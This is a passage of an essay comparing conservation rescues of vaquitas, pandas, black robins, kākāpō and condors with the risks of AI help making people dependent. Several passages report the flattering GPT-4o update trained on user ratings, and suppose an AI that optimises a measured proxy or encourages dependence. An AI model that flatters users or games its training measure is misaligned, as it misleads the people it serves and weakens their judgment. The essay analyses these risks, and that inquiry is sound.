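On 18 October 2017 the team caught a young female. She swam erratically in the pool and kept hitting its sides, so they released her after about four hours. Nobody knows whether she survived. On 4 November they caught an adult female that seemed calm at first. An ultrasound showed fluid building up in her lungs, and drugs cleared it. In the sea pen she appeared to be settling down, then suddenly got much worse. Her heart stopped as the team released her. Vets spent three hours trying to revive her, but she died. She had capture myopathy, in which the stress of being chased and caught damages the muscles,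 including the heart.

The team immediately stopped trying to catch vaquitas, and an independent panel agreed with the decision. Rojas-Bracho and colleagues think the original plan would have been better because it would have tested the chase, the handling and the enclosure separately. They also think such work should begin while a species still has hundreds of members, so that a team can practise on young males and learn from a death. For example, a chick died early in the California condor recovery programme, but the keepers changed their methods and the programme saved the species.

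The decision to capture vaquitas in 2017 is easier to criticise now than it was then. Their numbers had recently been falling by more than a third each year, so they seemed almost certain to go extinct if left in the sea, but they have survived so far. *Vaquita Research Campaign 2025* (Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, 2025) reports that observers probably saw 7 to 10 different vaquitas in September 2025, including at least one or two calves. This is a minimum, because vaquitas are hard to spot and range beyond the area the observers searched most closely. The survey found no evidence that the steep decline was continuing. Concrete blocks with hooks that snag nets now protect the area where vaquitas spend most of their time.

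A fifth of the sightings were outside the area with the blocks, and Cárdenas-Hinojosa and colleagues asked for immediate protection there. In October 2026 Mexico instead shrank the area of its gillnet ban by 86%, to 1,562 square kilometres. President Claudia Sheinbaum said this would help fishing communities, according to *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area* (Martinez and Morland, 2026). Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who led the capture study, told Martinez and Morland he hoped a smaller area would be easier to police. The biologist Gerardo Ceballos called the change a concession to pressure from people who wanted to exploit the area. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026) points out that the government had never fully enforced the larger ban.

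### Leaving animals alone behind a fence

An alternative to rescues like these is to leave animals alone. Dutch conservationists tried this in the Oostvaardersplassen, a reserve of about 56 square kilometres near Amsterdam, on land reclaimed from the sea. In the 1980s and 1990s managers released cattle, horses and red deer there. The ecologist Frans Vera hoped the herds would graze the land as wild animals did before farming.

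The managers believed that the food supply would limit the herds, as it does in the wild, so they did not feed them in winter. Rangers shot animals that seemed too weak to live until spring, to spare them a slow death. But a fence kept the herds from leaving to look for food, and the reserve had no wolves. The herds grew during mild winters until they had far more animals than the land could feed in a hard one.

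The reserve had about 5,230 large grazers in the autumn of 2017 and about 1,850 by spring. Rangers had shot around 90% of the animals that died, before they could starve. Protesters threw hay over the fence, and the authorities began emergency feeding late in the winter. The province then adopted a committee's recommendation to cap the herds at 1,500 animals. Managers moved some horses to other reserves and began shooting healthy deer to reduce the herd.

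In the Oostvaardersplassen, people had chosen the species, put up the fence and left out the predators, so leaving the animals to go hungry was as much a human decision as feeding them would have been. Vera's supporters could reply that wild grazers also starve in hard winters, and that the new policy still kills animals every year. That is a fair defence of letting nature take its course, but only where nature made the conditions. Similarly, an AI that had taken over most of the world's farming could not excuse itself from a famine by saying that it respected human autonomy.

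The managers also had plenty of warning. Many animals had died in earlier winters, and an international committee had advised them in 2006 and 2010 to shoot weak animals earlier and give the herds more shelter.

### Counting panda cubs

The giant panda programme had enough attention and money. In the 1990s Chinese breeding centres and foreign zoos set out to build a captive population that could survive if the wild one collapsed, and eventually to release some of the young. Foreign zoos pay China up to about $1 million a year to borrow a pair. US rules require American zoos' payments to support pandas in the wild.

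The number of captive pandas rose from a little over a hundred in the mid-1990s to more than 700. By 2024 China had released only about a dozen captive-born pandas. That October Mara Hvistendahl reported in the New York Times that China had taken more pandas from the wild than it had released. No panda born in an American or European zoo had ever been released into the wild. Pandas rarely mate in captivity, so breeders relied heavily on artificial insemination, which had killed at least one panda and injured others.

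A second New York Times investigation, published a few weeks later, found that China had spent millions of dollars from the American zoos on things like roads and apartment buildings. US regulators had known about problems with the accounts and had sometimes frozen payments. The loans continued, and Washington's National Zoo received a new pair of pandas the month the first investigation appeared.

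Defenders of the programme say that it taught people how to keep pandas alive and breed them, and that the captive animals are a safeguard against extinction in the wild even if they are never released. They also point to the wild population, which rose from about 1,100 in the 1980s to nearly 1,900 by the 2010s, according to Chinese surveys. The IUCN moved the species from endangered to vulnerable in 2016. Releasing pandas is also difficult. The first captive-bred panda that China released, in 2006, died within a year, apparently after a fight with wild pandas.

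These are good reasons to have a captive population and to release its members slowly, but they do not explain why breeders kept trying so hard to produce more cubs once they had several hundred pandas. The wild population also grew more because of a logging ban and new reserves than because of births in captivity. The programme has probably not harmed the species, but it has harmed some captive pandas to produce cubs that the wild population did not need. Cubs were still valuable because they attracted visitors to zoos and gave China more animals to lend.

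This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When there were only a hundred captive pandas, a rise in births was good evidence that the programme was working. But people can raise the number of births without helping wild pandas, and they have a reason to do so once money and prestige depend on births.

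AI developers face the same problem because they cannot train a model directly on whether it has helped someone, so they have to use something they can measure, such as whether users liked its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, and the new version flattered them. It endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the model because the measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

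### Which failures more knowledge would prevent

A superintelligence would probably not have killed the ferrets. It could have worked out how the virus would behave in a new species, or at least recognised that it didn't know. It might also have predicted that a chase would kill a vaquita, and found a gentler method or left the animals in the sea. But more knowledge would not have removed the need to hurry, because Mexico had known for twenty years that gillnets were killing vaquitas and had still failed to keep the nets out of the water.

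The Tsavo rhinos died even though KWS had the information it needed. Better science would not have helped unless the people with the test results had passed them on and the people in charge had acted on them. An AI working alone might find it easier to act on what it knows than a government agency does. But developers already run AI systems as large teams of agents, and one agent can fail to tell the others what it has found.

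In the Oostvaardersplassen, the managers and the protesters disagreed mainly about values. Both knew that animals would die in a hard winter, but the managers thought this was an acceptable part of a natural process and the protesters did not. A better forecast would have shown how many animals would die, but would not have settled whether to let it happen. Knowledge is also of limited use when harm appears only after several generations, because by then the helpers may have no easy way to undo it.

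Knowledge helps even less when a measure has replaced the aim. Panda breeders knew that producing cubs in zoos was different from having pandas in the forest, but they were paid and praised for cubs, so they produced cubs. More skill only made them better at it, and a more capable AI would likewise find more ways to raise whatever number its training had rewarded. Knowledge can help the people who choose the measure, because they may notice that it differs from the aim and choose a better one. It will not change the behaviour of an agent that has come to want the measure for its own sake. An AI that wanted people to say they were happy could know that they were miserable and still care only about what they said.

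## Help that makes the helped depend on it

Some help works for years and still leaves the animals less able to manage without it. The best-documented case is the black robin, a small bird from the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. Conservationists saved it partly by putting its eggs back into its nests.

### Eggs on the edge of the nest

Introduced mammals had wiped out the black robin everywhere except on one small island. In 1976 wildlife staff moved the last seven birds to a neighboring island, where their number fell to five. By 1980 only one pair was breeding, and every black robin alive today descends from that pair.

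*Human-Assisted Spread of a Maladaptive Behavior in a Critically Endangered Bird* (Massaro, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2013) describes how laying eggs on the nest rim spread among black robins as the species began to recover. In 1984, one of the five females laid an egg on the rim instead of inside the nest. Black robins don't incubate rim eggs, so these eggs never hatch unless somebody moves them. The staff put them back inside the nest or gave them to tomtits, a related species, to incubate. The eggs were healthy, and chicks hatched from them. By 1989, 18 of the 35 females were laying on the rim, and a fifth of that year's eggs were rim eggs.

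The staff stopped moving eggs in 1990. Researchers monitored nests again from 2007 to 2011 without moving any eggs, and an average of 9% of females laid rim eggs.

Natural selection normally keeps a habit like this rare. In the later study, clutches with rim eggs averaged 0.5 fledglings, compared with 1.03 for normal clutches, so a rim-laying female had about half as many young to inherit the habit. Moving the eggs removed that disadvantage. Biologists call this relaxed selection, meaning that a harmful trait survives and spreads because outside help prevents the harm. The help gave rim-layers no advantage over other females. Massaro and colleagues think the trait spread through chance and inbreeding, which have large effects in a tiny population.

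This explanation assumes that rim-laying is inherited. The founding female and her four daughters laid normally, but 15 of her 24 granddaughters laid on the rim. Massaro and colleagues used the family tree to compare 64 single-gene models, which differed in which founder carried the rim-laying variant, whether a female needed one copy or two, and whether the gene was on a sex chromosome. In the model that fitted best by far, one copy was enough to make a female lay on the rim, and the founding male carried one copy, which had no visible effect in him because males don't lay eggs.

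Each bird has two copies of the gene, so the founding pair had four, one of which was the rim-laying variant. Massaro and colleagues estimate that by the end of 1989 about 100 of the population's 268 copies were the rim-laying variant. Its numbers had grown a hundredfold, but its share had risen only from 25% to 37%. The variant was therefore common from the start, and moving the eggs mainly kept selection from making it rarer.

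The genetic evidence is good but not conclusive. The most probable version of the single-gene explanation had a probability of 98%, but only compared with other single-gene versions. To test whether the trait was inherited at all, Massaro and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the rim-layers and normal layers at random in the family tree. Only 3.7% of the shuffled trees fitted the single-gene explanation as well as the real one did. This test can't rule out some other cause that runs in families.

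Nobody seems to have published a challenge to the genetic explanation since then. *Genomic trajectories of a near-extinction event in the Chatham Island black robin* (von Seth, van der Valk and colleagues, 2022) repeats that explanation and estimates that the trait persists at about 20%. But Massaro also co-wrote that paper, which was about harmful mutations in general, not this gene.

The same help also sped up the species' recovery. There were about 200 black robins by 1998 and 298 by 2021, and according to National Geographic, the recovery might have been much less dramatic if the staff had left the rim eggs alone. In 1984 there were only five females, so every egg mattered a great deal. By 1989 there were 35, and leaving the rim eggs would have meant losing a fifth of their eggs. That would have slowed the recovery but probably not endangered the species. With hindsight, the staff could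 probably have stopped a few years earlier.

People could stop moving eggs because about half the females still laid normally. If every copy of the gene had become the rim-laying variant, selection would have had no normal variant to favour, and people would have had to keep moving eggs indefinitely. Massaro and colleagues compare this possibility to the domestic silkworm, which, after about 5,000 years of human care, can no longer reproduce without people.

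Researchers can't directly compare the robins with a population whose eggs nobody moved, because there wasn't one. Pascoal, Shimadzu and colleagues (2023), in *Parental care results in a greater mutation load*, made such a comparison with burying beetles. Burying beetle parents feed and guard their larvae on the body of a small dead animal, but the larvae can survive without them. For 20 generations, the researchers let parents stay with their larvae in two populations, and in two others they removed the parents before the eggs hatched. They then mated brothers with sisters, which exposes harmful mutations that a healthy second copy of a gene would otherwise hide.

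When the inbred beetle larvae received no care, the lines whose ancestors had received care died out faster. It took one generation less for half of them to die out than in the other group. When parents cared for the larvae, the difference disappeared. Care had apparently let harmful mutations build up while hiding their effects, so the beetles came to need more of it. The difference was modest and appeared under severe inbreeding, but endangered species often have to inbreed.

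### Parrots and cranes that people raised

Help can also create dependence without changing an animal's genes. The kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, was down to 51 birds in 1995. National Geographic's *Can these chunky ground-dwelling parrots survive on their own?* describes how closely its keepers have managed it since. They give females their own feeding stations, which weigh the birds, incubate many eggs in huts while leaving decoys in the nests, and sometimes use drones to deliver sperm for artificial insemination. Between 1981 and 2019, they raised 52% of chicks by hand for at least ten days because the chicks were unhealthy or there were too few nests.

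Hand-rearing saved chicks, but the males that survived were less successful at fathering young. Digby, Eason and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden impacts of conservation management on fertility of the critically endangered kākāpō*, analysed 217 clutches laid between 1990 and 2019. They estimated the chance that a clutch would contain at least one fertile egg:

| The mother mated | Father raised in the wild | Father raised by hand |
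|---|---|---|
| Once | 64% | 39% |
| Repeatedly with one male | 72% | 50% |
| With several males | 84% | 66% |

Hand-reared mothers showed no similar effect. Digby and colleagues suspect that the males behave abnormally because they had too little contact with other kākāpō when young. Two males that keepers reared alone in the 1990s had imprinted on humans. But the study included only 12 hand-reared fathers, and because keepers often hand-reared sick chicks, early illness may explain part of the difference. If the cause is behavioural, the effect should be easier to undo than rim-laying, because a hand-reared male's sons would be unaffected if their mothers raised them in the wild.

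The keepers are now trying to do less. When there were fewer than 200 kākāpō, they considered it essential to save every chick. The Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō breeding season 2026* (2025) sets out plans to check nests less often, leave more eggs to hatch in them and reduce feeding in some areas. The department accepted that this might mean more eggs and chicks dying. The season still added a record 90 chicks, bringing the population to 325, according to the Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026). However, the department had predicted record amounts of the fruit that kākāpō feed to their chicks, so the result doesn't show that cutting back was harmless.

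This policy withholds help that could save some chicks, for the benefit of later generations. A keeper who cared only about the chick in front of her would save it by hand every time. The policy is easier to defend if one cares about the species, or about all the kākāpō that will have to live without keepers.

People have taught whooping cranes one skill and failed to teach them another. These North American birds learn their migration route by following older cranes. In 2001 conservationists began creating a new migratory flock in Wisconsin, where the young had no experienced cranes to follow. Keepers wore white costumes so that the chicks would not become attached to people, and pilots in ultralight aircraft led the young birds to Florida. After being led south once, the cranes returned in spring and made later migrations on their own.

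But the cranes often abandoned their nests, and by 2015 very few of their chicks had survived to fly. The US Fish and Wildlife Service ended the aircraft-led migrations after the winter of 2015–16 and favoured methods with less human involvement, such as letting captive adult cranes raise the chicks. It suspected that chicks raised by people in costume failed to learn something their parents would have taught them. Biting black flies also drove cranes off their nests, so the way the cranes were raised may have been only part of the problem.

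### Species that cannot do without management

A conservation-reliant species is one that would decline again if human management stopped. *Conservation-Reliant Species and the Future of Conservation* (Scott, Goble and colleagues, 2010) examined recovery plans for species listed under the US Endangered Species Act and classified 84% of the species as conservation-reliant. *Ex-situ avian sex skews* (Hall, Conroy and Potvin, 2025) says the number of such species is growing.

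Many of these species need management only because the original threat remains, so the 84% figure doesn't mean that help has weakened most of them. A ground-nesting bird on an island with rats needs people to control the rats, even if the bird is as healthy as its ancestors were. Removing the rats for good would end its reliance on people. A rim-laying robin would need help even on an island without predators, and would keep needing it unless people changed the robin itself.

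It can be hard to tell whether a species still needs help while the help continues. The Kirtland's warbler nests in young pine woods, mostly in Michigan. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in its nests, and the warblers raise the cowbirds' chicks at the expense of their own. Managers trapped cowbirds every year from 1972 and assumed they would always have to. When they began closing the traps in 2015, cowbirds laid in hardly any of the warblers' nests. The warbler no longer seemed to need the trapping, though it still needs people to provide young pine woods.

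Managers learned how much the robins and the warblers depended on them by withdrawing help, and both species coped. Each population was large enough by then to survive a bad outcome, but the test would not have been safe when the species was at its rarest.

### Enfeeblement and good care

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of a similar dependence in humans, called enfeeblement, in which people lose the skill or will to run their own affairs because machines do it for them. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) quotes Russell's description of humans as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

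Until now, every generation has had to learn to grow food, set broken bones and keep the water clean, because otherwise nobody would have done it. If machines do all this better, young people will have less reason to spend years learning it and older people will have less reason to teach them. The skills could die out even if the machines worked perfectly and nobody wanted people to become helpless.

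Losing a skill is not always bad, however. Most people can't make their own shoes, and they are better off buying them than learning how. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, don't count it as a loss of power when someone with satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if he needs it to see the world accurately, to judge things by his own values or to act on those values.

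That seems right as long as the help keeps coming, but it leaves out the danger the black robins faced, that the help might stop. The father in the care home loses little by forgetting how to cook while the kitchen is open, but a great deal if the home closes. A civilisation that could not feed itself without AI would be in a worse position, since it would have nowhere else to go. People also need some skill to tell whether help is any good. Someone who has never learned medicine can't easily tell a good diagnosis from a confident mistake.

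Russell's remedy is a culture that values autonomy, agency and ability. Rousse thinks this misses the greater danger, which is that people could lose the capacity to care about anything. Here "care" means more than wanting things to go well for someone else. It covers everything that matters to a person, including a garden, a friendship or a cause. Rousse argues that caring takes several skills, which people keep only by practising them:

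- noticing and being moved by something unexpected
- putting a vague concern into words
- committing to something without knowing how it will turn out
- making promises and holding one another to them

Suppose a man asks an AI to write a letter to a friend whose wife has died. The letter may be better than the one he would have written, but he has not had to work out what he wanted to say. If he does this for every letter, Rousse would expect him to become worse at knowing what he feels. Rousse's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. AI help could also have the opposite effect, since someone who no longer has to write dull letters at work might have more energy for the ones that matter to her.

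Rousse draws on two writers who think the solution is better care. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act for herself, rather than aiming at a result fixed in advance. For example, a father can tie his daughter's shoelaces faster than she can, but at some point he should let her do it badly. Brian Christian, who writes about AI, attributes enfeeblement to bad caregiving, in which a powerful AI would in effect spoil people. He adds that carers often act against what someone wants at the moment for that person's good.

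This is difficult to apply to adults. A parent may refuse to tie a child's shoelaces because the child will have to manage alone one day, and because parents are entitled to make some decisions for young children. An AI that refused to write a man's letter so that he would get more practice would be treating him like a child. The refusal would be easier to justify if he had asked for help becoming a better writer. Some researchers propose making people's future options an explicit goal for AI, but an AI with that goal would still have to decide what to do when people preferred convenience.

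### What people ask AI for, and how they rate it

Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations with an AI risk weakening people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated all but the purely technical ones for three kinds of risk: that the AI might give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with its own, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, it might confirm a user's suspicion that her neighbours are spying on her, declare her husband "toxic", or write a message to end her marriage, which she sends unchanged.

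Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe reliance on the AI. Some users asked it whether to shower or eat first, or said they could not think for themselves.

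In most of these conversations, users requested the help they got, asking "what should I say?" or "am I wrong?", and they generally accepted the answer. Some came back for a new script each time a romantic interest replied. Some later regretted sending a message the AI had written, commonly complaining that "it wasn't me". This is close to what worries Rousse, although a single conversation can't show whether someone has lost a skill or just didn't use it that day.

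Users gave these conversations higher ratings than average at the time. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have adopted the AI's moral judgments or sent messages it had written, but stayed high when they appeared to have acted on false things it had told them, presumably because they still believed them. Later approval was therefore misleading when the AI had damaged users' ability to see that something had gone wrong, though it was informative when they could still see it.

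These ratings came from people who chose to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and who may not be typical users. The study also mostly measured the potential for harm, since researchers could rarely see what users did next. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. Users might have changed, or different users might have started giving feedback.

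The ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train AI. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores an AI's answers during training and was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. An AI trained to score well with such a model could learn to encourage dependence without anyone intending it, much as the flattering version of GPT-4o learned to tell people they were right.

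### Taking the AI away

The simplest way to test whether AI has made people dependent is to let them use it for a while, then take it away and see how well they do. Managers did something similar with the robins. Education is a good place to try this test, because a tutor is meant to help students reach the point where they no longer need one.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. They practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised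 without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

The ordinary chatbot made students look more capable in the practice sessions while they were learning less. The hints avoided most of the harm, but even a large improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam.

Newer trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Half of 48 classrooms, chosen at random, used Google's AI in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49.

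The AI in this trial rarely did the students' work for them. It asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Students were mainly trying to get answers in only 5% of conversations. Teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the material afterwards. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more from the tutor than those who most needed help.

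*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a less impressive result from a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial tested Khan Academy's online mathematics practice together with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coached students and withheld answers. Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain from Khan Academy without AI. According to Chalkbeat, students mostly ignored the tutor, went off topic or tried to persuade it to give them the answer. The tutor fit Gopnik's account of good care, but most students did not want that kind of help.

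These trials tested different tutors in very different schools, so they don't give a single answer about whether AI tutors help. The gain was larger in classrooms where a teacher decided how students used the AI, while in Tennessee students could easily avoid the effort. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a 2026 trial with more than 6,000 students, starts from the same concern, that AI tutoring works only if students use it to reason through their mistakes.

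Skilled adults may also lose ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could explain some of the drop. But if the doctors did become less observant within a few months, experienced people can lose a skill much sooner than a society would stop teaching it.

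### How far the biology applies to people

Relaxed selection happens in humans too. *Parental care shapes the evolution of molecular genetic variation* mentions the view that modern health care has let harmful mutations accumulate. Caesarean sections are a close parallel to moving rim eggs. When a baby was too large for its mother's pelvis, both often used to die, and surgery now saves them. In *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans*, Mitteroecker and colleagues (2016) used a mathematical model to estimate that regular use of Caesareans had made this mismatch 10 to 20% more common. Nobody has confirmed the figure by measurement. Even if it is right, hardly anyone would say that doctors should let those mothers and babies die.

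The genetic mechanism is real in humans, but it is a minor worry about AI. An AI that greatly improved medicine could relax selection further, but the effects would take many generations to become serious. By then, an AI capable of providing that medicine could probably repair the harmful genes. Human populations are also far too large for chance to spread a harmful gene as it did among the robins.

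Enfeeblement works through learning instead. A student who lets a chatbot do her homework doesn't pass on a genetic weakness in mathematics, and her children can still learn it from someone else. Her situation is more like that of the hand-reared kākāpō or the cranes. People can also reverse the loss sooner, provided somebody still has the skill and is willing to teach it. But a skill can disappear faster than a gene, because a whole generation can fail to learn it at once.

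Unlike the robins, people can also foresee the problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that constant use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover when something went wrong. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. The autopilot remains available, so pilots can practise without waiting for it to fail. Employers and regulators can require pilots to practise, but nobody has similar authority over people who prefer to let an AI write their letters.

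## Captivity and what freedom is worth to an animal

Animals depend on people most in captivity, where keepers decide what they eat, where they go and whether they breed. In the 1980s American biologists set out to catch every living California condor, and some people who loved condors thought it would be better to let the species die out.

### Catching the last condors

The California condor is a vulture with a wingspan of about three metres, and it can fly 150 miles in a day. By the early 1980s only about 22 were left in the wild. The birds were dying too fast, often from poison. Many swallowed lead when they fed on animals that people had shot. Alagona (2004) explains in *Biography of a "Feathered Pig"* that they still had plenty of food and unused nesting sites, contrary to naturalists' long-held belief that condors mainly needed undisturbed wilderness.

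Six adult condors, 40% of the wild flock, died in the winter of 1984–85, leaving only one breeding pair. The Los Angeles Times' *State to Capture 4 Condors, Free Others* reports that California officials wanted to catch all the survivors, while the US Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to leave some free. The federal agency changed its mind at the end of 1985, and the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, sued to stop the captures. While the case was in court, a female that had produced five young died. Sports Illustrated's *Last Chance for the Condor* (1987) reports that someone had shot her, that she had lead poisoning, and that a bullet she swallowed while feeding had paralysed her gut.

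On Easter Sunday 1987 trappers netted the last wild condor, a seven-year-old male known as AC-9. All 27 surviving condors were now in captivity, and no condor had ever bred there.

Many of the objections to the captures were practical. In 1980, researchers had handled a wild chick so roughly that it died, and critics doubted that such slow breeders would produce enough young in captivity. Others feared that the condors' habitat would lose its protection once the birds were gone. Activists from the Chumash, a Native Californian people, wrote that their religion would suffer irreparable damage if no condors flew free. These objections were reasons to leave some birds in the wild, but not to prefer extinction to captivity.

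Some opponents of captive breeding preferred to let the condor go extinct. In 1981 the birdwatcher Rich Stallcup wrote a farewell to the condors, which Heneman reprints in *The condor recovery debate, 30 years later*. He wanted people to protect the birds' remaining range, leave them alone, and let them "die with the dignity that has always been yours". David Brower, the founder of Friends of the Earth, would rather have seen the condor extinct than bred in captivity, according to High Country News (2006). He thought a condor was only 5% flesh and feathers and the rest was its habitat, so keeping the birds in zoos could not save the condor.

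The biologist Carl Koford wrote in 1953 that a caged condor was "uninspiring, pitiful, and ugly" to anyone who had seen one soar. That describes the viewer's feelings, and the bird's may be quite different. Stallcup also claimed in the essay that a grounded condor couldn't be much happier than a grounded whale.

The practical doubts proved wrong. Condors bred well in captivity, and biologists began releasing them in 1992. AC-9 returned to the wild in 2002, after 15 years in captivity. At the end of 2025 there were 607 condors, 392 of them in the wild (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status*, 2026). In October 2026 seven more were released in Yurok country, near the California-Oregon border (Graham, *In the 1980s, California condors went extinct in the wild*, 2026). Earlier that year a pair from the flock there had become the first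 condors to nest in northern California in more than a century, although BenitoLink reports that the nest failed.

### How free the released condors are

Heneman asks whether people have saved the condor or are running a "free-range condor zoo". Each released bird carries a wing tag and transmitters. Staff put out clean carcasses for the flocks and try to catch every bird twice a year to test its blood. In 2026 biologists in Arizona and Utah trapped the four condors that had hatched in the wild there in 2025, and two needed treatment for lead poisoning, according to The Peregrine Fund's *A Season of Growth for California Condors, and a Celebration to Come* (2026).

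The wild condor flocks still need new birds from zoos. In 2025, 16 chicks fledged in the wild and 22 free-flying condors died, so the wild population grew only because people released 46 more. Since 1992, lead has caused half of the deaths with a known cause.

California banned lead ammunition for most hunting in the condors' range in 2008, and for all hunting statewide in 2019, yet the condors' exposure to lead kept rising. *Behavioral shifts mask the success of legislation and outreach for endangered species* (Bakker, Doak and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using 27 years of records from two California flocks. People were shooting more wild pigs, apparently often with illegal lead bullets, and the condors had become wilder. They spent less time near their release sites, and their visits to feeding stations fell by 52% in one flock and 85% in the other. A condor that finds its own food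 is more likely to eat a bullet fragment. After allowing for both changes, Bakker and colleagues found that the bans had reduced the lead in condors' blood.

Without releases, California's condor flocks would shrink by about 3% a year, while a flock in the Mexican state of Baja California that eats very little lead would grow by nearly 2%. Lead is therefore probably the main reason California's flocks can't yet sustain themselves.

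Disease has since given people another reason to handle the birds. In 2023 bird flu killed at least 21 condors in Arizona and Utah, about 18% of the flock there. *Safety and Immunogenicity of Poultry Vaccine for Protecting Critically Endangered Avian Species* (Katzner, Blackford and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers then tested a poultry vaccine. They took more care than the people who vaccinated the black-footed ferrets in the 1970s. The vaccine contained only killed virus, and they tried it on 20 black vultures, a common relative, before giving it to any condor. They then vaccinated three condors on each dosing schedule and waited to see whether those birds stayed well before vaccinating the rest. None of the 20 condors fell ill from the vaccine, and 16 produced antibodies. A vaccination programme followed.

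### Whether capture was good for the condors

Capture was better for the birds by one proxy for welfare, survival. In 1985 an official at California's wildlife department argued that the wild birds were dying so fast that all of them would probably be dead within a few years.

Captivity was also better for the condors' health, because they ate lead-free food. Lead can make a condor anaemic, disrupt its eating and cause its heart and kidneys to fail, according to National Geographic's *California's endangered condors have a surprising new foe* (2026). Many of the birds would have died of lead poisoning in the wild, rather than with the dignity Stallcup hoped for.

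Captive condors also reproduced faster, because a pair will usually lay another egg if keepers take the first. This was very good for the species, but it is weak evidence that the parents enjoyed their lives.

The condors' choices suggest the opposite. AC-9 avoided the trappers for months, and released condors increasingly abandon the feeding stations even though people supply food there. But a condor can't know that a dead pig contains lead, so its choice doesn't show that it would accept the risk of poisoning to roam.

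The last wild condors were probably better off being caught, unless captivity made them so miserable that the extra years were not worth living. The same reasoning gives some reason against releasing captive condors. In recent years, about 9% of wild condors have died annually, even excluding the bird flu outbreak. At that rate, a condor would live another 11 years on average, though condors can live for more than 60. A keeper who cared only about an individual bird's welfare might therefore keep it in the aviary, but whether she would be right depends on how much a condor loses by living there.

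### How long animals live in zoos

Captivity has often shortened elephants' lives as well as taken away their freedom, although people often assume that a captive animal gets a safer and longer life in exchange. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, Science, 2008) compared female elephants in European zoos between 1960 and 2005 with African elephants in Amboseli National Park in Kenya and Asian elephants working in Myanmar's timber industry, where they haul logs by day and forage in the forest at night.

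| Female elephants | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 |
| African, Amboseli, leaving out deaths caused by people | 56.0 |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 |
| Asian, born in the timber industry | 41.7 |

The figure for African zoo elephants is uncertain because Clubb and colleagues could not calculate its upper limit. They had stronger evidence that adults died early. In 2005, an adult African female in a zoo was still 2.8 times as likely to die in a given year as one in Amboseli, not counting deaths people caused there.

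A female Asian elephant's first pregnancy in a zoo had only a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to the age of one, compared with 83% in the timber industry. Zoos also imported Asian elephants from the wild, usually at three or four years old, and these lived longer as adults than those born in zoos. Something before birth or in early infancy had apparently done the zoo-born elephants lasting harm, and Clubb and colleagues suspected stress, obesity or both.

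The timber elephants were also captive and did hard physical work, yet they lived about twice as long as the Asian elephants born in zoos. How long captive elephants lived therefore depended heavily on how people kept them.

Scientific American reported that zoos objected to the comparison with Amboseli because 142 of the 1,089 elephants there had died from spearing, gunshots or other mishaps. Leaving out such deaths makes the wild look safer than it is, but Clubb and colleagues also calculated lifespan with them included, and it was still twice as long as in zoos. A more serious weakness of the comparison was that some of the data were decades old, and survival among African zoo elephants was already improving.

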